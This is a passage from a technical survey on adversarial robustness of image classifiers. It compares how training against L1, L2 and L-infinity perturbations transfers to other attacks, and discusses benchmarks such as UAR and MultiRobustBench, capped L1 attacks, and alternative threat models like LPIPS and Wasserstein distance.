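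Croce and Hein found the same weakness in five L-infinity-trained networks from RobustBench. Their accuracy was 50.9–65.6% under L-infinity attacks and 59.4–67.2% under L2 attacks, but only 5.0–10.8% under L1 attacks. The network with the best L-infinity accuracy, 65.6%, had 8.1% accuracy under L1 attacks, lower than a smaller network with 62.9% under L-infinity. The newer top-ranked L-infinity network that Scionis and colleagues measured has the same weakness.

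On ImageNet, the architecture also matters. The next table shows four L-infinity-trained networks and one L2-trained network.

| Network | Trained against | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Engstrom et al. | L-infinity | 29.8% | 17.7% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, Bai et al. | L-infinity | 36.7% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-S, Bai et al. | L-infinity | 35.6% | 40.1% | 3.1% |
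| XCiT-S | L-infinity | 41.7% | 45.3% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50, Engstrom et al. | L2 | 25.0% | 40.5% | 14.0% |

The two networks from Bai and colleagues are almost equally robust to L-infinity attacks, but under L2 attacks the transformer, DeiT-S, is more than twice as accurate as the ResNet-50, a difference that L-infinity scores alone would not show.

The zeros in the L1 column are partly due to the large budget of 255, which lets an attacker move more than 250 coordinates across their whole range. The convex-hull formula, applied to the L1 and L-infinity budgets, gives an L2 size of almost exactly 2, which is the L2 budget in the table. Some L-infinity-trained ImageNet models did much better at the L1 budget of 40 that Scionis and colleagues used, so a finding of "no transfer" can depend on the budget chosen.

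Robustness transferred least between norms on handwritten digits. A network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 90.0% accuracy at its training budget of 0.3, but only 8.4% at an L2 budget of 2 and 6.0% at an L1 budget of 10. The networks trained against L1 and L2 attacks both fell to 0.0% under the L-infinity attack, whereas their CIFAR-10 counterparts still classified about a third of the images correctly. The digit results used the full AutoAttack because the weaker pair of attacks is less reliable on digits.

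### Training for L-infinity can reduce L1 robustness

Networks may differ for many reasons, so following one network as its training changes is more informative. Croce and Hein fine-tuned already trained networks against a different norm, for three passes through the training data on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. The table shows three networks before and after fine-tuning against L-infinity attacks, with the same budgets as earlier.

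| Network and original training | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet-70-16, L2 | 43.1% → 58.5% | 81.7% → 73.5% | 34.6% → 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L1 | 22.0% → 44.2% | 64.8% → 66.6% | 60.3% → 25.4% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L2 | 25.0% → 31.5% | 40.5% → 40.1% | 14.0% → 7.5% |

All three networks would have moved up an L-infinity leaderboard while losing about half or more of their L1 accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a low correlation between two rankings, because each network is compared with an earlier version of itself that has the same architecture and earlier training.

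Fine-tuning against L1 attacks raised the L1 accuracy of an L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16 from 8.1% to 70.2% but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 33.9%. The previous best L1 accuracy was 60.3%, though for a smaller network without extra data. Such a quick improvement suggests that the network had learned something useful from L-infinity training that the L1 test did not detect.

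A further experiment supports this. After three passes of training against a mixture of L1 and L-infinity attacks, a ResNet-18 that had already been trained against L-infinity attacks reached 48.0% accuracy against L1 attacks, while one that had started undefended reached 38.5%. The second network was also much less accurate on unaltered images, at 66.6% compared with 82.3%.

### A few changed pixels

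Networks trained against L-infinity attacks are only slightly better than an undefended network at resisting attacks that change a few pixels. Zhong and Liu tested four such networks on CIFAR-10, all trained with strong recent methods at an L-infinity bound of 8/255, against an attacker who could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in any way. The networks classified between 84.6% and 92.4% of unaltered images correctly. Under an ensemble of Sparse-PGD and random search, their accuracy fell to between 5.3% and 6.7%, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network.

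Training against L2 attacks helped somewhat more on average, with four networks keeping 4.9% to 14.1%. Two L1-trained networks kept about 17%. But in one pair of ResNet-18s from the same paper, the L-infinity-trained network kept more than the L2-trained one (6.7% versus 4.9%).

Testing with SparseFool, a weaker attack than PGD₀, would have made the transfer of robustness look much larger. The four L-infinity-trained networks kept about 50% accuracy under SparseFool and 21% to 29% under PGD₀.

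Robustness also transfers poorly between sparse shapes. The network that Zhong and Liu trained against scattered pixels kept 61.7% accuracy when an attacker changed 20 scattered pixels, but only 26.7% when the attacker changed a single 5-by-5 block. A network trained against such blocks kept 55.9%, and an undefended network kept 1.7%. The two attacks change similar numbers of pixels, so the arrangement of those pixels matters too.

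### A benchmark of attacks that the defender has not seen

The attacks so far limit the size or number of changes to pixels. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added attacks that alter an image in other ways. They asked defenders not to train against any of the six attacks in the benchmark, so that a good score would show robustness to something new. One of the six is an ordinary L1 attack. The others are:

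- The elastic attack warps the image by shifting its pixels along a smooth field.
- The JPEG attack changes the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses, instead of the pixels, and limits the largest change to any coefficient.
- The fog attack adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that draws fog over the image.
- The snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of snowflakes at random places.
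- The Gabor attack covers the image with striped noise and adjusts features such as the direction of the stripes.

All these attacks use gradients to find harmful settings, so a network may handle randomly generated snow well and still fail under snow that an attacker has optimised against it.

The benchmark scores a network by comparing it with networks trained for the particular attack. For an attack A at six sizes ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

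UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ),

where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieves at that size. If a network's six accuracies add up to 200 and the six reference accuracies to 400, the score is 50. The mean score over the six attacks is called mUAR. Dividing by the reference accuracy keeps a network from getting a low score merely because an attack is hard for every network.

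Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on ImageNet-100 with various attacks and budgets. The table shows how a ResNet-50's scores changed with the budget of its L-infinity training.

| L-infinity training budget | Accuracy, no attack | UAR, L-infinity | mUAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
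| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training at a budget of 4/255 tripled the score on the six unseen attacks (mUAR), so robustness partly transferred. Larger budgets raised the L-infinity score further but lowered mUAR. Lower accuracy on unaltered images probably explains part of this decline but not all of it, because between training budgets of 4/255 and 32/255, that accuracy fell by 16% of its value and mUAR fell by 25%.

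L2 training gave better results on the unseen attacks. The best L2-trained network had an mUAR of 50.7, despite a slightly lower L-infinity score (79.6) than the network trained at 8/255.

The L-infinity score therefore separates undefended networks from defended ones, but it is a poor guide to mUAR among the highest-scoring networks. The rank correlation between the L-infinity score and mUAR is about 0.6 across the undefended network, the six L-infinity-trained ones and six L2-trained ones. Among the seven with an L-infinity score above 70, it is about −0.6. Seven networks with the same architecture are a small sample, and several had much larger training budgets than usual, so a typical leaderboard may not show this reversal.

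### Which shapes L-infinity training helps against

An average over six attacks hides large differences between them. Croce and Hein tested CIFAR-10 networks against fog, snow, Gabor, elastic, JPEG and three sparse attacks, and reported each result separately. The sparse attacks could change 18 scattered pixels, a 5-by-5-pixel patch anywhere in the image, or a one-pixel-wide frame around its edge. All four networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10s.

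| Attack | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | L2-trained | L1-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pixels | 0.1% | 7.3% | 13.2% | 40.9% |
| Patch | 8.1% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 41.3% |
| Frame | 2.6% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 21.1% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 36.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| Snow | 3.9% | 35.9% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Gabor noise | 35.0% | 52.5% | 43.5% | 41.2% |
| Elastic | 0.2% | 59.4% | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 5.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
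| Union of all eight | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 8.6% |

L-infinity training improved accuracy under seven of the eight attacks, including by almost 60 percentage points under the elastic attack. It was the best of the three kinds of training against frames, snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortions. These results are evidence against the view that adversarial training protects a model only against the perturbations used in training.

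Fog is the exception, with a loss of 11 points. The L-infinity-trained network was also about 12 points less accurate than the undefended one on unaltered images, so the loss under fog may have little to do with the attack.

Among sparse attacks, L1 training works much better than L-infinity training against scattered pixels and patches, but L-infinity training works better against frames, even though a frame can completely change 124 pixels. The JPEG row is also surprising, because that attack limits the largest single change, as an L-infinity attack does. But the limit applies to frequency coefficients instead of pixels, so L-infinity training on pixels gives almost no protection.

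Croce and Hein chose attack sizes at which the networks differed, so their figures are useful for comparing networks but not for judging which attack is more dangerous. The L1-trained network's 40.9% accuracy against 18-pixel attacks is also probably too high, because Croce and Hein ran only random search. Zhong and Liu's ensemble of attacks left other L1-trained networks with about 17% accuracy at 20 pixels.

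An attacker can also set different limits in different parts of the image. In *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) allowed larger changes in the background than in the foreground, reasoning that people pay less attention to the background and can still recognise the object. They trained a network at an L2 budget of 2. When they then allowed a perturbation of size 2 in the foreground and 20 in the background, its accuracy fell below 10%. They describe their L-infinity results as similar.

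The background limit was ten times the training budget, so this result reflects the size of the perturbations as much as their placement. The test set had only 100 images. Still, the result shows that a network can fail under perturbations that barely change the object.

### MultiRobustBench

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a public leaderboard for robustness to many attacks on CIFAR-10. It ranked 16 models under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. Eight of the types are L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, elastic distortions, two JPEG attacks, an attack that shifts pixels slightly (StAdv) and one that shifts colours (ReColor). The ninth limits a perturbation's LPIPS distance, which compares a neural network's internal features for the original and perturbed images and matches human judgement better than the norms do. The ranking includes no L0 attacks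 or patches.

For each attack and strength P, the competitiveness ratio is

CR(P) = 100 × acc(P) / acc*(P),

where acc is the model's accuracy and acc* is the accuracy of ResNet-18s trained directly against that attack at that strength. A model with 30% accuracy where those networks reach 60% has a ratio of 50. The average score is the mean ratio over the 180 combinations and the case of no attack, and the worst-case score is the lowest of these ratios.

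A network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks with additional data had the best average score, 67.76. A network trained only against L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44. A network from the same paper as the second, with the same architecture but trained against L-infinity attacks instead, came seventh.

The best worst-case score was 3.30, which Dai and colleagues correctly describe as worse than random guessing. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels, so a program that always answered "cat" would be right on 10% of images whatever the attacker did, and its score could never fall below 10.

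Elastic distortions seem to have a large effect on the worst case. Dai and colleagues trained further networks against LPIPS attacks and tracked the worst-case ratio for each attack type. During training, the ratios for the other types generally rose, but the ratio for elastic attacks fell, lowering the overall worst case. Adding elastic attacks to the training made little difference. These networks were not the 16 on the leaderboard, so the experiment does not establish how high the leaderboard's scores would be without elastic attacks.

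The worst-case score also depends on which attack strengths are tested. Because it is a minimum, adding a stronger version of an attack can lower it but never raise it. The tested strengths go well beyond the usual budgets, up to 0.1 for L-infinity (about three times the usual 8/255), 2.5 for L2 (five times the usual 0.5) and 30 for L1. At the top of each range, the benchmark compares a model trained at an ordinary budget with a ResNet-18 trained for exactly that strength. A worst-case score of 3.30 therefore shows that every model has a severe weakness somewhere in these ranges, but it doesn't show that small distortions defeat them all.

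L-infinity training also helps against elastic attacks, but only over a limited range of sizes. At a size of 0.125, Croce and Hein found that it helped more against elastic attacks than against any other shape. MultiRobustBench tests sizes up to about 1, and over this wider range elastic attacks were among the hardest to resist. Kang and colleagues saw the same pattern in an L2-trained network, which seemed to withstand small elastic distortions but failed under large ones. Even so, an L-infinity-trained model had the highest average ratio for elastic attacks on the leaderboard, 38.48.

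Dai and colleagues also tested whether two common ways to raise L-infinity accuracy, larger networks and extra training data, help against other attacks. Among L-infinity-trained ResNets, the smaller networks had better average scores than the larger ones. Adding a million synthetic images to the training data raised a ResNet-18's average score but did not significantly change its worst-case score. Gains in L-infinity accuracy may therefore bring broader robustness when they come from more data than when they come from a larger network.

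In 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training, which fine-tunes a defended model whenever a new attack becomes known. Plain fine-tuning can erase earlier robustness, as it did when Croce and Hein took networks trained against one norm and fine-tuned them against another. To limit this loss of robustness, Dai's method adds a training penalty for large differences between the network's output scores for the original and perturbed images.

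## Do L1 attacks need large changes to single coordinates?

L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few coordinates. An L-infinity limit rules out such changes, which seems to explain why networks trained against L-infinity attacks keep so little accuracy under L1 attacks. But an L1 attacker can also spread the same total change over many coordinates. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues measured how often L1 attacks still succeed when no single coordinate may change by much. On undefended networks, the attacks lost very few of their successes. On networks trained against L-infinity attacks, L1-APGD lost more than a tenth of its successes even when the limit was loose.

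### A cap on every coordinate

The study keeps the L1 budget B and adds a cap c on the change to any single coordinate. The attacker may use any perturbation δ with

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

A cap of 1 has no effect, because the pixel range already stops any coordinate from changing by more than 1. The tighter caps in the study are 64/255, 32/255, 16/255, 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255. Each cap allows every perturbation that a tighter cap allows. An attacker who uses the whole budget B under a cap c must change at least B/c coordinates. With a budget of 4, the minimum is 32 coordinates at a cap of 32/255 and 510 at a cap of 2/255.

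*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) already limited both the number of changed pixels and the size of each change. Shirian and colleagues hold the total change fixed and vary only the cap on each coordinate, which shows how much an attack depends on concentrating its change in a few coordinates.

The attack has to respect the cap during its search, so it projects onto the capped set after every step. If v is the perturbation after a gradient step, L1-APGD's projection formula only gains the cap c:

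|δᵢ| = max(0, min(|vᵢ| − λ, c, rᵢ)).

As before, rᵢ is how far coordinate i can move, and λ shrinks all the changes equally until they fit the budget. This formula is called a clipped soft threshold.

Suppose the image is again (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.99), the budget is 0.9, and a gradient step has produced (1.2, −0.3, 0, 0). Without a cap, the projection gives (0.8, −0.1, 0, 0). With a cap of 0.65, λ is 0.05 and the projection gives (0.65, −0.25, 0, 0), which still uses the whole budget. Clipping the uncapped result to 0.65 would give (0.65, −0.1, 0, 0) and leave 0.15 unused.

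### Three attacks and one ratio

Shirian and colleagues put this projection into three existing attacks and changed nothing else. One of the attacks, L1-APGD, adapts the number of coordinates it changes per step.

Another is SLIDE, which Tramèr and Boneh designed because the steepest L1 step changes only one coordinate, making plain PGD very slow. SLIDE instead changes the 1% of coordinates with the largest gradients, all by the same amount, and skips coordinates that have already reached the end of their range.

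The third attack, FMN, comes from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021). It is a minimum-norm attack, so its L1 limit varies during the run. Until FMN finds an error, it sets the limit using a linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. After that, it lowers the limit slightly when the current image is misclassified and raises it slightly otherwise, with adjustments that shrink over the run.

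Each attack ran once, for 100 steps. The measure of interest is the retention ratio,

R(c) = success rate with cap c / success rate without a cap,

where both rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The selected cap is the tightest one tested that has a retention of at least 95%. For example, L1-APGD succeeded on 96.0% of images against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255, a retention of 96.5%. In a test on half of the images, the next tighter cap, 8/255, retained only 90.5%, so the selected cap is 16/255.

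### Results on undefended networks

The main experiment tested three attacks on each of six undefended networks, for a total of 18 settings. The L1 budget was 20 on ImageNet and 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where 12 is usual. The table lists the selected caps in steps of 1/255.

| Network | L1-APGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 8 | 32 | 16 |
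| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 | 32 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

No setting needed a cap above 32/255, an eighth of the pixel range. At the selected caps, the median retention was 97%. The median fall in peak change was 80%, and the effective support, which measures how many coordinates share the change, nearly tripled. Two settings show how much the details vary:

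| | L1-APGD on ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SLIDE on CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected cap | 4/255 | 32/255 |
| Success without a cap | 89.03% | 89.31% |
| Success with the cap | 84.99% | 88.09% |
| Retention | 95.45% | 98.63% |
| Fall in median peak change | 96.69% | 48.40% |
| Rise in median effective support | 742.95% | 31.17% |

The 95% threshold is arbitrary, but a 90% threshold gives the same median cap, 8/255. A 99% threshold raises the median to 32/255, and five of the 18 settings then need a cap of 64/255. The last few percent of successes therefore depend more on large changes than the rest do.

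### When a cap costs little

Suppose the score is linear, and an attacker can change the input by at most B in total and by at most c in any coordinate. If every coordinate has room to change by c, the best attack changes the B/c coordinates with the largest weights by c each, which raises the score by B times the average size of those weights. Lowering c forces the attacker to use coordinates with smaller weights too, but this weakens the attack only slightly if the largest weights are similar in size.

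The four-coordinate image shows both cases, with a budget of 0.9. With weights (1.5, −0.2, 0.1, 0.8), the best uncapped perturbation raises the score by 1.226. Capping the change to each coordinate at 0.4 forces more than half of the total change onto coordinates that have smaller weights or little room to change, and the gain drops to 0.697, or 57% of the uncapped gain. With weights (1.5, −1.4, 1.3, 0.8), the uncapped gain is 1.34 and the capped gain is 1.29, or 96%.

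Suppose an image has a realistic size of 3,072 coordinates, their weights follow a normal distribution, and the L1 budget is 4. Without a cap on the change to each coordinate, the attacker uses the whole budget on about eight coordinates. A cap of 32/255 spreads the budget over 32 coordinates and keeps about 88% of the uncapped attack's gain. A cap of 8/255 keeps about 73%, and a cap of 2/255 keeps about 56%.

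These losses are much larger than the 5% of successes that the attacks could lose at their selected caps. Real networks' weights may be flatter than normally distributed ones, but a simpler explanation is that the budget is often larger than necessary. An attack with twice the budget it needs can lose a quarter of its gain and still succeed, so a capped attack that retains 95% of its successes may have lost more than 5% of its strength.

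The results at smaller budgets fit this explanation. When Shirian and colleagues halved the budget, ten of the 18 settings needed a looser cap, eight kept the same one and none could use a tighter one. They suggest that a larger budget gives an attack more room to redistribute its changes. Surplus strength would produce the same pattern, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

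### Are the capped perturbations really different?

A capped perturbation might have a lower peak only because its L1 size is smaller. To check this, the researchers measured the L1 size of each successful capped perturbation and ran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its budget. The table shows the medians.

| Attack and network | Peak, capped | Peak, uncapped | Effective support, capped | Effective support, uncapped |
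|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 0.063 | 0.306 | 90.2 | 37.2 |
| SLIDE, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 0.126 | 0.285 | 55.1 | 38.1 |
| L1-APGD, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.457 | 1,769.5 | 215.2 |
| SLIDE, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.154 | 980.5 | 502.3 |

The attacks made the same total change to within a few parts in a million, so the difference lies in how they distributed it. Even the broadest perturbations in the table are sparse compared with those of an L-infinity attack, since an effective support of 1,769.5 is only about 1.2% of an ImageNet image's 150,528 coordinates.

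Clipping a finished perturbation works far worse than applying the cap during the search. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, L1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when the cap applied throughout the search, but on only 46.7% when the researchers clipped its uncapped perturbations. For FMN the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%, a gap of 88 percentage points. FMN stops at the smallest perturbation it can find, which barely crosses the decision boundary, so almost any clipping makes the image correctly classified again. The capped search can also use more of the budget than that smallest perturbation did. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how much FMN needs large changes, but it shows why a test of concentration has to build the cap into the search.

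More computing time had little effect. With five restarts instead of one, L1-APGD's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.6% to 98.1% without a cap and from 91.8% to 93.9% with a cap, and retention was 95.8%. Running FMN for 500 steps instead of 100 gave a retention of 96.3%.

The capped images were also closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS and DISTS, which both compare a network's internal features. On ImageNet, L1-APGD's median LPIPS distance fell by 68% at its selected cap, FMN's by 38% and SLIDE's by 26%. DISTS fell by 62%, 33% and 18%. The distances also fell when the researchers compared only images on which both the capped and the uncapped attack had succeeded. The lower peak is probably the reason, because across all these perturbations higher peaks were associated with larger distances, but broader spread was not associated with smaller ones. No people judged the images,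 so the study did not test whether the capped perturbations are harder to see.

### Retention depends on the uncapped attack

The ratio's denominator is the success rate of the uncapped attack, which may have missed errors. On ImageNet's ViT-B/16, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap, 78.75% with a cap of 32/255 and 67.25% with a cap of 4/255, so retention at 4/255 is 106%. Every perturbation allowed under the 32/255 cap is also allowed without a cap, so the uncapped search must have missed many errors. Measured against 78.75%, the 4/255 cap keeps only 85% of the successes and would not qualify.

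One possible reason is that a cap makes the search easier. For the same total change, a concentrated perturbation has a larger L2 size, and the linear approximation that gradient attacks rely on gets worse as the L2 size grows. The study does not test this explanation, but it does show that the search is part of the reason uncapped attacks succeed less often. In a separate test on 700 images with ImageNet's ResNet-50, L1-APGD succeeded 4 percentage points more often with a cap of 64/255 than without one. With five runs instead of one, the gap shrank to 2 points. Even with 500 steps, FMN succeeded on 95.0% of images with the cap and 90.3% without it.

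On CIFAR-10, the uncapped attacks were closer to the best known result. AutoAttack's L1 version succeeded on 98.5% of 1,000 images, compared with 96.2% for L1-APGD and 95.7% for FMN. The general finding for undefended networks probably still holds after these corrections, but individual caps could easily change by a step or more.

SLIDE's uncapped runs used its original projection, while its capped runs used the exact one, which Croce and Hein had found slightly improves the attack. The switch may therefore have raised the capped success rates and made SLIDE seem less dependent on large changes to single coordinates than it is. Shirian and colleagues acknowledge that SLIDE's ratios do not isolate the effect of the cap.

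### What this means for an L-infinity test

In eight of the 18 settings, the selected cap is within the usual L-infinity budget, which is 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The L-infinity test therefore allows every perturbation that obeys the cap, and the L1 attacks find most of their errors with these perturbations. The test also allows a much larger total change, about 96 on CIFAR compared with 4 for the L1 attacks.

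But these networks are undefended and fail L-infinity tests anyway, so they don't show whether a network that passes an L-infinity test is still vulnerable to capped L1 attacks. If a network resists every perturbation up to 8/255 on some image, any L1 attack that succeeds on that image must change at least one coordinate by more than 8/255. L-infinity training should therefore make L1 attacks more dependent on large changes, because it removes many of the errors that small changes can cause.

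### Networks trained against attacks

Shirian and colleagues ran L1-APGD and SLIDE on four adversarially trained networks, with the same budgets as before. Two of the networks are XCiT transformers trained on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022).

| Network | Trained against | Selected cap, L1-APGD | Selected cap, SLIDE |
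|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12 | L-infinity | no cap | 4/255 |

On both XCiT networks, L1-APGD fell below 95% retention at every cap tested, even 64/255, which lets a coordinate change by a quarter of its range. Retention was also below 90% at every cap, so L1-APGD always lost more than a tenth of its successes. This would be expected if the perturbations that still work after L-infinity training are mainly concentrated ones.

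SLIDE's results on ImageNet seem to contradict this, since capping its changes at 4/255 did not make it less successful. All its capped perturbations there were within the network's L-infinity training budget, and even well-trained networks often misclassify images perturbed within such a budget. The best model that Debenedetti and colleagues trained on ImageNet classified 73.8% of unaltered images correctly, but only 47.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. SLIDE is also unlikely to find very concentrated perturbations on ImageNet, so a cap should have little effect on it. Each of its steps changes about 1,500 coordinates by less than 1/255, and its uncapped perturbations on the undefended ResNet-50 were already much more spread out than L1-APGD's.

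The ratios for trained networks also rest on few successful attacks. Without a cap, L1-APGD broke only 8.7% of the images that the L1-trained network had classified correctly, and 28.5% for the CIFAR-10 XCiT. The 8.7% is about 750 images, which is enough to estimate a ratio, but they were the easiest to attack. Retention on them is weak evidence about the other 91%, which might break only under a larger budget. The ImageNet XCiT classified just 731 images correctly, and L1-APGD broke around 21% of them. Losing 5% of those successes means losing about eight images, so the exact cap for that network could be due to chance. The study tested only two L-infinity-trained networks, both of the same design, so it gives a first indication of how such networks behave rather than a general rule.

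A companion paper, *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026), supports that indication with stronger networks, including WideResNet-94-16, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench. With a total budget of 12 and no cap, L1-APGD succeeded on 84.0% of the images that network had classified correctly. With caps that varied around 12/255, it succeeded on 32.6%, even though the total budget was about 48. On a CIFAR-100 network, success fell from 88.9% to 49.2%. On ImageNet it rose from 44.5% to 69.0%, but the total budget grew almost fortyfold, from 60 to about 2,360.

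For the CIFAR networks, the cap itself probably caused a large part of the fall in attack success, though the capped search may also have been less thorough. Shirian and Vadaei warn against attributing these differences to the cap, because the total budget changed as well. But the total increased for these networks, which can only help the attacker, so it cannot explain the fall. In the L-infinity benchmark, AutoAttack at 8/255 finds errors on about 21% of the images that this CIFAR-10 network initially gets right, so 33% with somewhat larger caps is plausible.

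The same paper also gives the clearest example of how retention can mislead. Its own attack steers changes towards coordinates that had large gradients in the original image. On WideResNet-94-16, with a total budget of about 48, it succeeded on 17.98% of images with the caps and 18.01% without them, so retention was almost 100%. But L1-APGD succeeded more than four times as often with a quarter of the total budget when it was free to make large changes. The high retention of the paper's own attack is therefore poor evidence that large changes hardly matter for this network.

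## What would a test or defence that covers more shapes look like?

A broader test would let the attacker make more kinds of change than one norm ball allows, and a broader defence would have to resist all of them. Researchers have proposed several broader sets of allowed changes. Each is somewhat less convenient to use than a norm, and a network that has to resist several shapes usually does somewhat worse on each.

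### The case for and against norm bounds

A norm bound defines an exact set of perturbations. Two laboratories that test at 8/255 search the same set, so their scores are comparable, and a verifier can try to prove that nothing in the set causes an error. An error within a small bound is also a real weakness, because the model's answer changes when the picture hardly does. Carlini and colleagues defend norm-bounded tests for much the same reasons.

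Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers rarely face such a limit. Someone who uploads a pirated film may alter it visibly, as long as people still want to watch it. Other attackers only need an input that raises no suspicion, and some can send anything they like. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original.

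A defender of norms can answer that we learn nothing about the classifier from a fallen sign, while a norm test isolates a fault in what the network has learned. That is fair, but the defender then concedes part of the objection. On this view, a better norm score is evidence about the network, and papers should not present it as protection against a particular attacker.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that distance in a norm does not reliably match how similar two images look to people. Two images can look alike but be far apart in every norm, for instance when one is a slightly shifted copy of the other. Images that are close in a norm can also look different. In the paper's online studies with handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, participants frequently took the original and the altered image for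 different digits or objects, even though the alterations stayed within norm limits from earlier work.

A test can be useful without containing every harmless change. Including changes that alter what people see is a more serious problem, because the test then penalises a model for agreeing with people. A smaller budget would help, but it would also exclude more harmless changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this conflict with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255, left it recognisable, while another perturbation of the same size turned it into something else. No L-infinity budget can admit the first three and exclude the fourth. But 240/255 is 60 times the usual ImageNet budget, so the example doesn't show that the usual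 budget is too large.

### Unions of norms

The simplest extension keeps the norms and lets the attacker choose among them. The allowed set is the union of the L1, L2 and L-infinity balls, and an image counts as robust only if the attacks under all three norms fail. Each norm keeps its own budget and attack algorithms.

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether a union also covers an attacker who combines two kinds of change, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. On a linear score, the attacker gains nothing by combining two norms. If the first budget alone could raise the score by G₁ and the second by G₂, the mixture raises it by at most βG₁ + (1 − β)G₂, which is never more than the larger of G₁ and G₂. Their CIFAR-10 network came close to this, with 61.1% accuracy under the union of L1 and L-infinity attacks and 58.0% under mixtures of them.

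Mixing L-infinity changes with small rotations and shifts was much more effective, reducing accuracy from 65.7% under the union to 56.0% under the mixture on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on handwritten digits. A union therefore covers only a list of known attacks, and combining two of them can produce an attack that isn't on the list.

### Learned perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use the LPIPS distance instead of a norm. If φ(x) is the list of a neural network's internal features for image x, suitably scaled, the distance is

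d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂,

and the attacker may use any image x′ within a fixed distance of x. They trained networks against such attacks and tested them on five other types of attack. Under the union of those five, their networks were more than twice as accurate as the next best ones.

A later test was less favourable to the perceptually trained CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, compared it with other networks on eight unseen attacks, from scattered pixels to fog. It withstood all eight on 8.0% of the images, which was more than the 2.0% for an L-infinity-trained network but less than the 8.6% for an L1-trained one, though the perceptually trained network had a different architecture.

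The main weakness is that a neural network computes the distance. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that adversarial attacks work on all such distances, so an attacker may find an image that looks very different from the original but has a small measured distance from it. The allowed set is also not convex, so an attack can project onto it only approximately.

### Wasserstein distance

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat an image's brightness as a mass that the attacker can move around. The Wasserstein distance is the least work that turns one image into the other,

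W(x, x′) = min Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ,

where Πᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from pixel i to pixel j, Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit between them, and the masses in each image add up to 1. Suppose a white dot on a black background has a hundredth of the image's brightness. Moving it by one pixel changes two coordinates across their whole range, so the L-infinity size is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. Small shifts, rotations and distortions are all cheap in this sense.

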